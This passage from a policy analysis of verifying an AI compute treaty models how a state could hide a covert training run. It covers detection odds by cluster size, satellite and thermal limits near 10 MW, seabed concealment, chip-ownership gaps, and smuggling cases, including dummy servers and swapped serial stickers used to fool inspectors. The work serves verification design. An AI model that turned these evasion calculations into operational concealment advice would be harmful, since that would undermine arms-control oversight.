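If the loss is four times the value of the model, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of detection is below 20%. The rougher rule earlier put this limit at 25% because it left out the value of the model, which a cheater who is stopped also loses. In terms of cumulative hazard, the condition is H < ln(1 + V/C), or H < 0.22 here. The quiet run in the example has a 15% chance of detection, so it would be worth attempting. To deter it, the verifier would have to raise the loss to nearly six times the value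 of the model, or raise the chance of detection.

The same condition appears in the theory of *inspection games*, mathematical models in which one player checks whether another is obeying a rule. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives it for arms control in general and then adds false alarms, which also harm a state that obeys. Suppose that a false accusation would harm an honest state by as much as the secret model is worth, and that inspectors falsely accuse it 10% of the time. A state that complies then expects to lose 0.1 × V, which raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 20% to 22%.

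False alarms also create a commitment problem. If inspectors were sure that the state was complying, they could avoid false alarms by not inspecting, and then the state would cheat. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can solve this problem by announcing a false-alarm rate in advance and credibly sticking to it. At the right rate, complying is the state's best response. This is an argument for fixing the frequency of searches in an AI treaty rather than deciding it each year.

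V and C are hard to quantify. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the deterrent effect of its inspections "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects the effect to grow with its ability to detect violations.

Response time complicates the condition, because a verifier who is too late to stop a run can still punish it. In the three-month example, the quiet run and the fast one both have an 85% chance of producing a model. But the chance of being discovered at any point before training ends, including the last three months, is 19% for the quiet run and 35% for the fast one. If every discovery carries a penalty of four times the model's value, V, the quiet run has an expected gain of about 0.1 × V and the fast run an expected loss of about 0.6 × V. A slow response therefore mostly helps states that don't much mind being exposed afterwards. The quiet run is clearly better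 for the covert adversary, because it wants to avoid exposure.

Finishing sooner can also be valuable in itself, which pushes in the opposite direction. Daley thinks a large enough lead in AI might give the leader a lasting and decisive advantage. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Tobias Sytsma of RAND (2026) argues that a capability tends to get cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. On that view, a secret model would gradually lose its value as more rivals could afford one like it. An agreement that held everyone else back would slow this loss.

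In the example with no response time, a constant h0 of 0.2 a year and a best size of 17,800 chips, suppose the model loses half its value for each year that training takes, and the loss if caught is twice its initial value. Using 17,800 chips minimises the chance of detection, at 16%, and gives an expected gain of 0.29 times the initial value. With 25,000 chips, the chance of detection rises to 17%, but training finishes 46 days sooner and the expected gain rises to 0.32. The gain is higher because the chance of detection barely changes with size near its minimum, while training time falls considerably. This calculation leaves out the time needed to build the cluster. If 25,000 chips took much longer to gather than 17,800, the advantage would disappear.

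### Abrupt and protracted diversion

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar choice for decades. A state that wants material for a bomb can take it from a declared stock all at once, which the IAEA calls *abrupt diversion*, or in small amounts over a long time, which it calls *protracted diversion*. The IAEA measures both against the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

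An abrupt diversion leaves a noticeable shortage in the stock, so inspectors can find it by visiting between the annual inventories and counting. A protracted diversion may never leave a shortage large enough to notice on a single visit, so inspectors look for it by comparing the records with measurements over the whole accounting period.

Measurement error limits the second method. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, puts the gap between recorded and measured stock at 0.5% to 1% of throughput in plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. At a pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is half to one significant quantity. Cochran concludes that a state could divert a significant quantity undetected in a year from a plant of this size, and in about a month from a large commercial plant.

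Adding up measurements over a longer period can make small losses of nuclear material easier to distinguish from measurement error, but it delays the result. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, which compares statistical tests for nuclear plants, starts from the premise that no test can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. Verifiers of AI agreements would face the same trade-off wherever they have to combine weak signals over time to detect a violation.

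Inspectors decide how quickly they must detect a diversion by starting from how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds of either, 1 to 3 months for material still in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These *conversion times* correspond to the run duration T. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

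Cochran quotes the matching *timeliness goals* from an older edition of the agency's glossary: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran finds the estimate for metal realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. That makes the one-month goal puzzling, because a state could finish the components between two visits.

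Cochran's larger objection is that even a month would be far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state, and too short for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. In the notation used here, L is longer than T. A state that knows the inspection schedule and starts right after a visit can be stopped only if inspectors return within T − L. Because T − L is negative here, no frequency of inspection is enough, which leaves only deterrence through punishment.

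If an AI agreement relied on comparable diplomacy, responding to a violation might well take months. A 29-day run on 100,000 chips would then finish before anyone could stop it, just as a stock of plutonium metal could be made into a weapon before diplomacy took effect. A 289-day run on 10,000 chips would still leave time to act.

### Inspections as a game over time

The calculations above hold the hazard rate fixed while the cheater chooses a cluster. A real verifier would also choose when to look, and a real cheater would respond. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) models this for a single known facility over a year. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to catch any violation. Before that, the inspector makes one interim inspection, which has some chance of catching a violation already under way. The inspected state can start cheating whenever it likes. Its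 gain grows steadily with the time until detection, and it pays a fixed penalty when it is detected.

Suppose that there are no false alarms, that the state can see when the interim inspection takes place, and that the inspection always catches an existing violation. The state can either start at once and cheat until the interim inspection, or wait for the inspector to leave and cheat until the end of the year. Waiting is better if the inspection comes early, and starting at once is better if it comes late. The inspector does best by inspecting at mid-year, which makes both plans equally unattractive. The state can then gain at most half a year's worth of cheating, so a penalty larger than that deters it. Without the interim inspection, the penalty would have to exceed a full year's gain.

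A less reliable inspection should come earlier. If it catches an existing violation only half the time, a state that starts at once has a good chance of going undetected all year, so the inspector has to make waiting more attractive to restore the balance. The best date is then four months into the year, and the penalty needed for deterrence rises to two thirds of a year's gain.

The solution changes if the state can't see the inspection and has to decide in advance when to start cheating. The inspector's best plan is then to choose the inspection date at random, within roughly the first 63% of the year if the inspection is perfectly reliable. The penalty needed falls from 50% of a year's gain to 37%. This favours methods that a cheater often can't observe, such as satellite surveillance and intelligence gathering, over announced visits of the same quality.

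Whether the game fits covert training depends on what the cheater wants from the chips. A gain that grows steadily with time suits a hidden cluster that does research or runs existing models, since each extra month is useful. It suits a training run less well, because the main reward comes at the end. Avenhaus and Krieger (2018), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish "playing for time" from games with a *critical time*, the longest a violation may go on before detection stops being useful. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) introduced this critical time into the study of deterrence. For a training run it is T − L, which makes the critical-time games the closer match. (A half-finished model may have some value, so the truth is probably in between.)

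Less of this work deals with computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model from RAND in which a cheater splits one training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The model covers known, rented chips rather than a hidden cluster, and the obvious remedy is for providers to share information so that the threshold applies to the whole run.

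### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A state diverting nuclear material needs no more equipment to take 8 kilograms of plutonium in one night than to take it over a year. A covert training project needs more chips to finish sooner, and a run that is ten times faster brings roughly ten times the setup exposure if γ is 1. The abrupt option is therefore less attractive to an AI cheater than to a nuclear one, at least if the agreement makes chips hard to obtain in secret.

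The accounts that expose a protracted diversion cover only declared material, so a covert run on unregistered chips leaves no discrepancy in them. No final inspection is certain to catch the violation either, because inspectors don't know where to go. The amount of plutonium in a significant quantity changes only when experts revise their estimates, but the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so an inspection interval short enough for this year's runs could be too long for next year's.

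States can also change plans halfway. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between "hiding" (pursuing a weapon in secret) and "sprinting" (racing for it openly), and note that a hiding state may start to sprint if it fears exposure. An AI cheater could do the same by moving a half-finished run onto its declared chips. If it had ten times as many declared chips as hidden ones, it could finish the last 70 days of a hidden run in a week. A verifier that took a week to respond would then be too late if it detected the run during those 70 days. The power to shut down declared data centres quickly is therefore part of the defence against hidden ones.

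## Engineering estimates and satellite searches: power, heat and buildings

No agreement is in force, so there are no violations to count, and the examples so far use invented hazard rates. Engineers can still estimate how a cluster of a given size would look from outside and how many legitimate sites look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten do this for clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW.

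### Cooling equipment at three sizes

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres and has to get rid of 10 MW of heat. Sites of that power usually use cooling towers, which evaporate water, or large water-cooled chillers. Towers of this kind only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, so they normally belong to much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a row of towers beside such a small building would look out of place. But there are several million smaller commercial buildings, so even 3% is a large number, and the argument also depends on what the towers look like. At a 10 MW site they stand on the ground in tall arrays, unlike the small rooftop units on some ordinary commercial buildings.

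Manufacturers' standard designs for 1,000 H100-equivalents use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes with fans that sit on the roof or on a pad next to the building, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices use them too. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container with packaged air-conditioning units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings, so nothing visible from above would help an analyst identify it. An aircraft or drone could take sharper pictures, but they would show the same ordinary equipment, and the suspected state can close its airspace.

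The change between 1 and 10 MW is probably more gradual than the switch from chillers to towers suggests. A typical air-cooled chiller removes roughly 1 MW of heat, so a 1 MW site needs one or two and a 10 MW site about ten. Some large sites also use chillers instead of towers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its catalogue of AI data centres, identifies the cooling units at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as air-cooled chillers, although the site's computing equipment draws over 800 MW. A lot of cooling on a small building looks odd, and each added chiller makes it look odder.

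### How many innocent sites look the same

Verifiers can also search electricity records for training clusters, which draw nearly constant power, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's counts of other data centres, which resemble training clusters most closely.

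| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres above this power, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The first and last rows come from a 2023 industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought the count above 10 MW was probably too low because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. They gave no figure for 1 MW, so the middle row shows only that the number must lie between the other two.

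These counts imply a rough value for the size exponent, β. If inspectors make the same number of visits a year to candidates of each size, their chance of visiting the right one is inversely proportional to the number of candidates. Between 100 kW and 10 MW, size grows by a factor of 100 and the number of data centres falls by a factor of between 8 and 90, which gives an exponent between 0.4 and just under 1. Because the exponent is below 1, a larger cluster would be somewhat safer for the cheater if inspectors had to search only among data centres.

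Including ordinary buildings reverses this. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the United States alone has millions of commercial customers with loads around 100 kW. If there were a million candidates at 100 kW and 2,000 at 10 MW, the exponent would be about 1.35, and a smaller cluster would be safer for the cheater. That advantage shrinks as the verifier gets better at ruling out hospitals and supermarkets without visiting them.

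Monitoring power also requires the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators never appears in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see it mainly as a complement to imagery, which can miss a building that looks ordinary from above but draws a suspicious amount of power.

### The test behind the 10 MW limit

The claim that satellites reliably reveal sites above 10 MW rests on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program designed to identify whether a building in a satellite image is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites in the test.

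Four misses are only weak evidence that the program cannot recognise small sites. A program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. With 95% confidence, the result only rules out a success rate above 53%. There were also no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW to test the program on, so it could start to fail anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret without knowing the number of sites. The true success rate could be as low as 74% if there were ten sites, or 90% if there were thirty. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate. If one hidden cluster stood among 100,000 buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of the others, inspectors would have to rule out about 1,000 buildings to find it.

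Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this. They write that one analysis can show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that it is impossible below that. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that no public study reflects. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles to searching, which could stop a verifier well before the technical limits do.

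### Searching for sites that nobody hid

Deciding whether a given building is a data centre is much easier than finding one in a whole country. The best public evidence on finding them is Epoch AI's catalogue of 96 AI data centres. Their computing equipment can draw 15.1 GW in total, or 157 MW on average, which is about sixteen times Clymer's limit.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Earlier in the year, Koopmanschap and Barten had put its coverage at 15% of AI chips. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on those that opened in 2024 or later, so the missing share does not measure how much a state could hide. But the owners of the catalogued sites issued press releases and applied for permits. The analysts expect to miss obscure sites below 100 MW, which could add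 up to a significant share of the total.

Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, other databases or social media before they search satellite images. For instance, a *New York Times* article alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They knew that some of these were in Madison County, so they searched images of the area for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and compared these with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Analysts looking for a secret site would have no newspaper article to start from, and perhaps no known sister site for comparison.

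Once they have a location, the analysts look for three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They can estimate the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. At most other sites with a known value, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. The estimate can be far off when the analysts misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

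Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the massive chillers an AI data centre needs are hard to hide. Amazon's standard design is an exception because it has no obvious fans outside. One such data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, which probably draw more than 10 MW. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space. For now, some sites above Clymer's limit lack the visible fans that are supposed to reveal them, even though Amazon wasn't trying to conceal them.

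A second assessment, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, mainly considers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no distinctive outline. Its author concludes that even for large sites, satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding a data centre from scratch. The author had contributed to Epoch AI's catalogue, so the two sources are not fully independent.

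The study's first case is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units. The owner announced the project that October. In April 2025 it stated that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Free images were enough to contradict the owner once analysts knew the site was a data centre, but not to identify it as one beforehand.

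The other case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, critics sent an aircraft to photograph the site, and the photographs showed 35. Of these cases, this one comes closest to catching a violation, but the site was famous and in a country where anyone can charter a plane.

A systematic search would also be expensive. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the author recommends a resolution of 50 centimetres or better for identifying equipment. At the lowest price, a single set of images of a country the size of China would cost about $140 million. Governments with their own satellites could do it for less, and empty desert would not need to be photographed every month. But someone would still have to examine the images, and cloud can hide a site for long periods.

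### What thermal imaging adds

An ordinary satellite camera records reflected sunlight, so a finished data centre looks much the same whether its computers are running or not. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, says in a press release that its image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, distinguishes active chillers and transformers from dormant ones. The claim is physically plausible. A 10 MW cluster in a 2,000-square-metre building gives off 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, about five times as much as the midday sun delivers. Much of that heat leaves as warm air or water vapour instead of heating the roof, so a thermal camera would capture only part of it.

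Satellite resolution has improved greatly. SatVu's image has a resolution of 3.5 metres, as do images from its newer satellite, HotSat-2, which launched in March 2026. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building covers about 160 pixels. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the resolution of the public satellite Landsat 8 as 100 metres, at which the same building would fill only a fifth of one pixel.

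Thermal imaging affects the choice between cluster size and run duration mainly by raising the daily chance of detection during the run. Ordinary satellite images are most useful during construction and show little afterwards, while a thermal image can show that a supposedly empty warehouse is using megawatts of power. A 289-day run gives a satellite about ten times as many chances to pass over on a clear day as a 29-day run. These chances are not independent, because an analyst who mistakes a warm building for a bakery once will probably do so again. Thermal imaging shortens the list of suspicious buildings, but someone still has to find out what is producing the heat.

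How well it would work in practice is unknown. The Federation of American Scientists study leaves that question to future research, and the Rockdale image showed a large site whose location was already known.

### When the owner is hiding the site

The 10 MW limit applies to sites in plain view. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't fully rule out even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they caution that it is very uncertain how well concealment can work.

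Two other methods, network monitoring and ground sensors, do little to narrow the range. Intelligence agencies can monitor network traffic, but the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, and transfers in or out are small and occasional. Ground sensors can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from the machinery, even at an underground site that no satellite can see. But they have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

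Teague and colleagues have studied one form of concealment in detail, placing a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW. Existing submarine cables carry more power than that, and seawater would cool the machines better than air. The largest underwater data centre in operation, near Shanghai, draws only 2.3 MW and is not fully submerged.

The greatest obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and many common repairs require a person to unplug and clean a cable. Teague and colleagues think that a rich state could make up for the lack of access with a great many spare parts and connections, but that this would take a lot of money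 and time.

Such a site would be easiest to detect while the state was installing it. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables this would need. Most can be tracked by their radio transponders. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. After installation, the heat would usually disperse before it reached the surface, and the electrical hum would resemble that of ships and wind farms. Listening devices would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, mostly inside the state's own waters.

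In the hazard model, an underwater cluster has a high setup exposure and a low hazard rate once it runs. Without repairs, that would favour a small installation and a long run. But the number of breakdowns depends on total chip time, so at Llama 3's failure rate a 10^26 FLOP run would have about 1,400 interruptions whether it used 10,000 chips or 100,000. If a fixed share of those interruptions required a ship, the visits would add the same total risk at every cluster size, as when β = 1.

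Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where repairs are easier and deliveries attract less attention. They think a site on land might be easier to detect once it is running, but that this matters less than the difficulty of secretly building one at sea.

### A step near 10 MW

If the engineering estimates are right, the hazard from satellites stays close to zero while the cluster resembles an ordinary building, rises steeply somewhere around 10 MW, and then levels off, because extra size does little to help an analyst who can already recognise the site. The hazard therefore doesn't follow a smooth power law. In the earlier example, which had a sharp limit at 10,000 chips and left out construction, a cheater could do equally well with a cluster just below the limit or with one of 100,000 chips that finished in 29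 days.

Including construction changes the result a great deal, because satellites can detect the most during building work. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from planning to opening, far longer than the 29-day run. Suppose, again using invented rates, that analysts notice a site above the limit at a rate of 0.9 a year, both during the run and during one year of visible building work, and that the size-independent hazard adds 0.1 a year during the run. A 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips then has a 62% chance of detection. The building work alone would give a 59% chance. For a site just below the limit, the chance stays at 8%.

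But the cheater would have to know where the limit is. The largest site Clymer missed drew 3.2 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists, in its study, is confident only about sites of 50 MW and above, so the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 50 MW. The last column of the table assumes that the limit is equally likely to fall in each doubling of size within that range. Both columns include the year of building work for any site above the limit and assume 1,000 chips per megawatt.

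| Cluster | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Chance of detection if the limit is 10 MW | Chance if the limit is between 3 and 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 chips | 2.6 years | 23% | 23% |
| Just under 10,000 chips | 289 days | 8% | 39% |
| 20,000 chips | 145 days | 73% | 50% |
| 100,000 chips | 29 days | 62% | 62% |

In this example, a cheater who is unsure of the limit does best to stay well below it, running 3,000 chips for more than two and a half years and accepting a higher risk from disloyal staff. The doubt alone raises the cheater's lowest achievable risk from 8% to 23%, so a verifier benefits from keeping its real abilities secret.

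These figures depend heavily on the assumption that building work takes a year. A state that moved its chips into an existing building might need only a few weeks of visible changes to the power supply and cooling. If the work took one month instead of twelve, the chance of detecting a 100,000-chip cluster would fall from 62% to 14%. That cluster would then be safer for the cheater than one of 3,000 chips, and safer than one of 10,000 unless the cheater knew for certain where the limit was.

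Satellites add little to the chance of detecting smaller training runs. A cluster just below 10 MW reaches 10^24 FLOP in about three days. A cluster of 3,000 chips takes ten days and one of 1,000 chips takes 29, and at those sizes a site probably looks like part of a hospital. Over ten days, a hazard of 0.1 a year that doesn't depend on cluster size adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of detection. To enforce MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP against hidden clusters, a verifier would have to rely almost entirely on evidence from before the run, when the state gathers its chips and staff.

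Better chips weaken the limit further, because a site's visibility to satellites depends on its power and heat rather than its computing capacity. Epoch AI's catalogue entry *Google Omaha* estimates the site's capacity as of September 2026 at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 2,290 per megawatt. At those rates, the capacity that fits under 10 MW would rise from 8,400 to 22,900 H100-equivalents in two years. If utilization stayed the same, a 10^26 FLOP run just below the limit would then take 126 days instead of 344.

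A cheater would benefit only if it could still get new chips. A state that hid H100s before the agreement began would have to stay within the same limit of roughly 10,000 chips for as long as it used them, though better algorithms could still shorten its runs.

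## Chip records and smuggling cases: what procurement reveals

A state has to buy a cluster's chips only once, while the cluster gives off heat every day it runs. Most of the risk from procurement is therefore setup exposure, b × N^γ, which a shorter run doesn't reduce. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million and 100,000 cost $3.1 billion.

### Chips without a known owner

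Epoch AI keeps the main public database of who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who used it in 2026, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of this remainder could also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. (They write "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* equates a million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the total.)

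Koopmanschap and Barten think a million H100-equivalents might be missing, but that figure is a judgement based on data that are not very precise. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had inflated that category, and the world total, by around the same amount.

The word "traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did. It estimated Nvidia's total sales and divided them among the largest customers using earnings reports, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending, without following individual chips. Bloomberg's analysts put Amazon's share of Nvidia's revenue at 6% in August 2024 and at 7.5% five months later. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.5% of the world's stock, so differences of this size could easily hide it.

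Most owners in the "Other" category are probably not hiding anything. Epoch AI thinks the majority of the category's Nvidia chips may belong to smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. Many of the rest belong to national AI projects outside the United States, and Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors with access to chip makers' and distributors' sales records could presumably identify most of these owners quickly.

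Conversely, chips with a known owner can be missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press investigations that found Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, but inspectors could do more with this gap than with a million chips whose owners are unknown, because they would know which company to question.

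Epoch AI has since added smuggled chips as a separate category of owner and published a database of imports. Its *AI chips* reports that, by that count, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. These figures locate chips only by country, so they don't identify the buildings that house them.

### Smuggling on the scale of a training cluster

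The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the resulting smuggling cases are the closest thing to a record of illegal chip procurement. Two of these cases roughly match the cluster sizes compared so far.

The larger case involves the server maker Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that three men connected with the company had a firm in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). At least $510 million worth went to China. Epoch AI estimates that the whole order contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s because many were newer models.

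In the smaller case, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes shipments worth $300 million, including one order of 27 H100 servers for $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server holds the usual eight.

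| Case | Quantity | Period | Checks and evidence in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million of them sent to China | 2024–2025 | Company audit, government inspection, a recording |
| Earthmade, California | $300 million of servers | 2023–2024 | False documents about the destination |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips, including attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | Over $50 million in transfers linked to China |
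| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 older A100 chips exported, 50 H200s stopped | From 2023 | An intercepted shipment, $3.89 million in transfers from China |

The Hao Global figures come from the Justice Department's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* and, for the transfers, from the Texas broadcaster KEDT (2025). Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives the quantities for Janford Realtor, a front company. The Daily Signal reports on an alleged conspiracy in Georgia that began in 2023 and included a single order of more than $100 million.

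These reports give little information about what first made investigators suspicious, so the last column lists the evidence they later had. The Super Micro case is the most detailed, and it suggests that inspections can be fooled. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the company's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyer had already sent the real servers to China and that the team was shown non-working dummies. At eight chips per server, almost 17,000 chips would be missing. A recording from December, just before a US Commerce Department inspection, allegedly shows the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026, while the Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

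Exposure also came late. Epoch AI notes that the indictment dates the $510 million of deliveries to April and May 2025, about ten months before the charges. At the average price of the whole order, those servers would amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a single buyer to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 100 days. The government put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian firm before it filed charges, but a hold doesn't recover chips already shipped. In the Earthmade case, at least 21 months passed between the 2023–2024 shipments and the charges, more than twice the length of a 289-day run.

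Small purchases leave records too. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one H100 server. Chinese government records also showed universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

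### How much smuggling goes unnoticed

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure averages two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in reported cases, subtracts an allowance for false allegations and failed deliveries, and scales up the rest to account for unreported schemes. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each one handles. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) used a method like the second to estimate a total of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. Much of Epoch AI's model of sellers comes from CNAS (2025).

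To estimate total diverted computing capacity from the reported cases, Epoch AI assumed what share of it is discovered, using a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. It chose these values partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so they are not evidence of how often smugglers get caught. They can still serve as a range of values to try in the model of setup exposure.

Suppose that a scheme to smuggle 80,000 chips has a 25% chance of exposure and that the cumulative hazard grows in proportion to the number of chips. The hazard is then 0.29 for the whole scheme, or 0.036 per 10,000 chips, a little below the invented 0.05 used earlier. With a constant hazard of 0.2 a year during the run, the cluster least likely to be detected in a 10^26 FLOP run would have 21,000 chips. That size would rise to 35,000 if the scheme's chance of exposure were 10%, and fall to 8,900 if the chance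 were 80%. If the 25% applied to a scheme of 10,000 chips instead, it would be 7,400. The uncertainty about smuggling changes the answer by a factor of about five, which is modest given how little anyone knows about the inputs.

### Whether exposure grows with quantity

The 12 cases in Epoch AI's list of diversions range from a college student with 6 chips to Super Micro's 80,000. Only three involved 400 chips or fewer. But in 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in the Chinese market, many of them selling dozens of chips a month. This could mean that small schemes usually escape detection and large ones don't, or that many of the distributors bought their chips from a few large smugglers, in which case there were few small schemes to catch.

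Court records can't show whether large smuggling schemes are more likely to be exposed than small ones, because they leave out every scheme that was never exposed. Suppose investigators have exposed three small schemes and two large ones. Those five cases would fit a total of six small schemes and four large ones, which would mean that half of each kind were exposed and size made no difference. They would also fit a total of 300 small schemes and two large ones, which would mean that the chance of exposure was 1% for small schemes and 100% for large ones.

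A smuggling scheme's size is also hard to separate from its duration, since a scheme that goes unnoticed for two years will be large partly because it lasted that long. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme grew more brazen over time, and TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that Liaw allegedly pushed the buyer to place larger orders.

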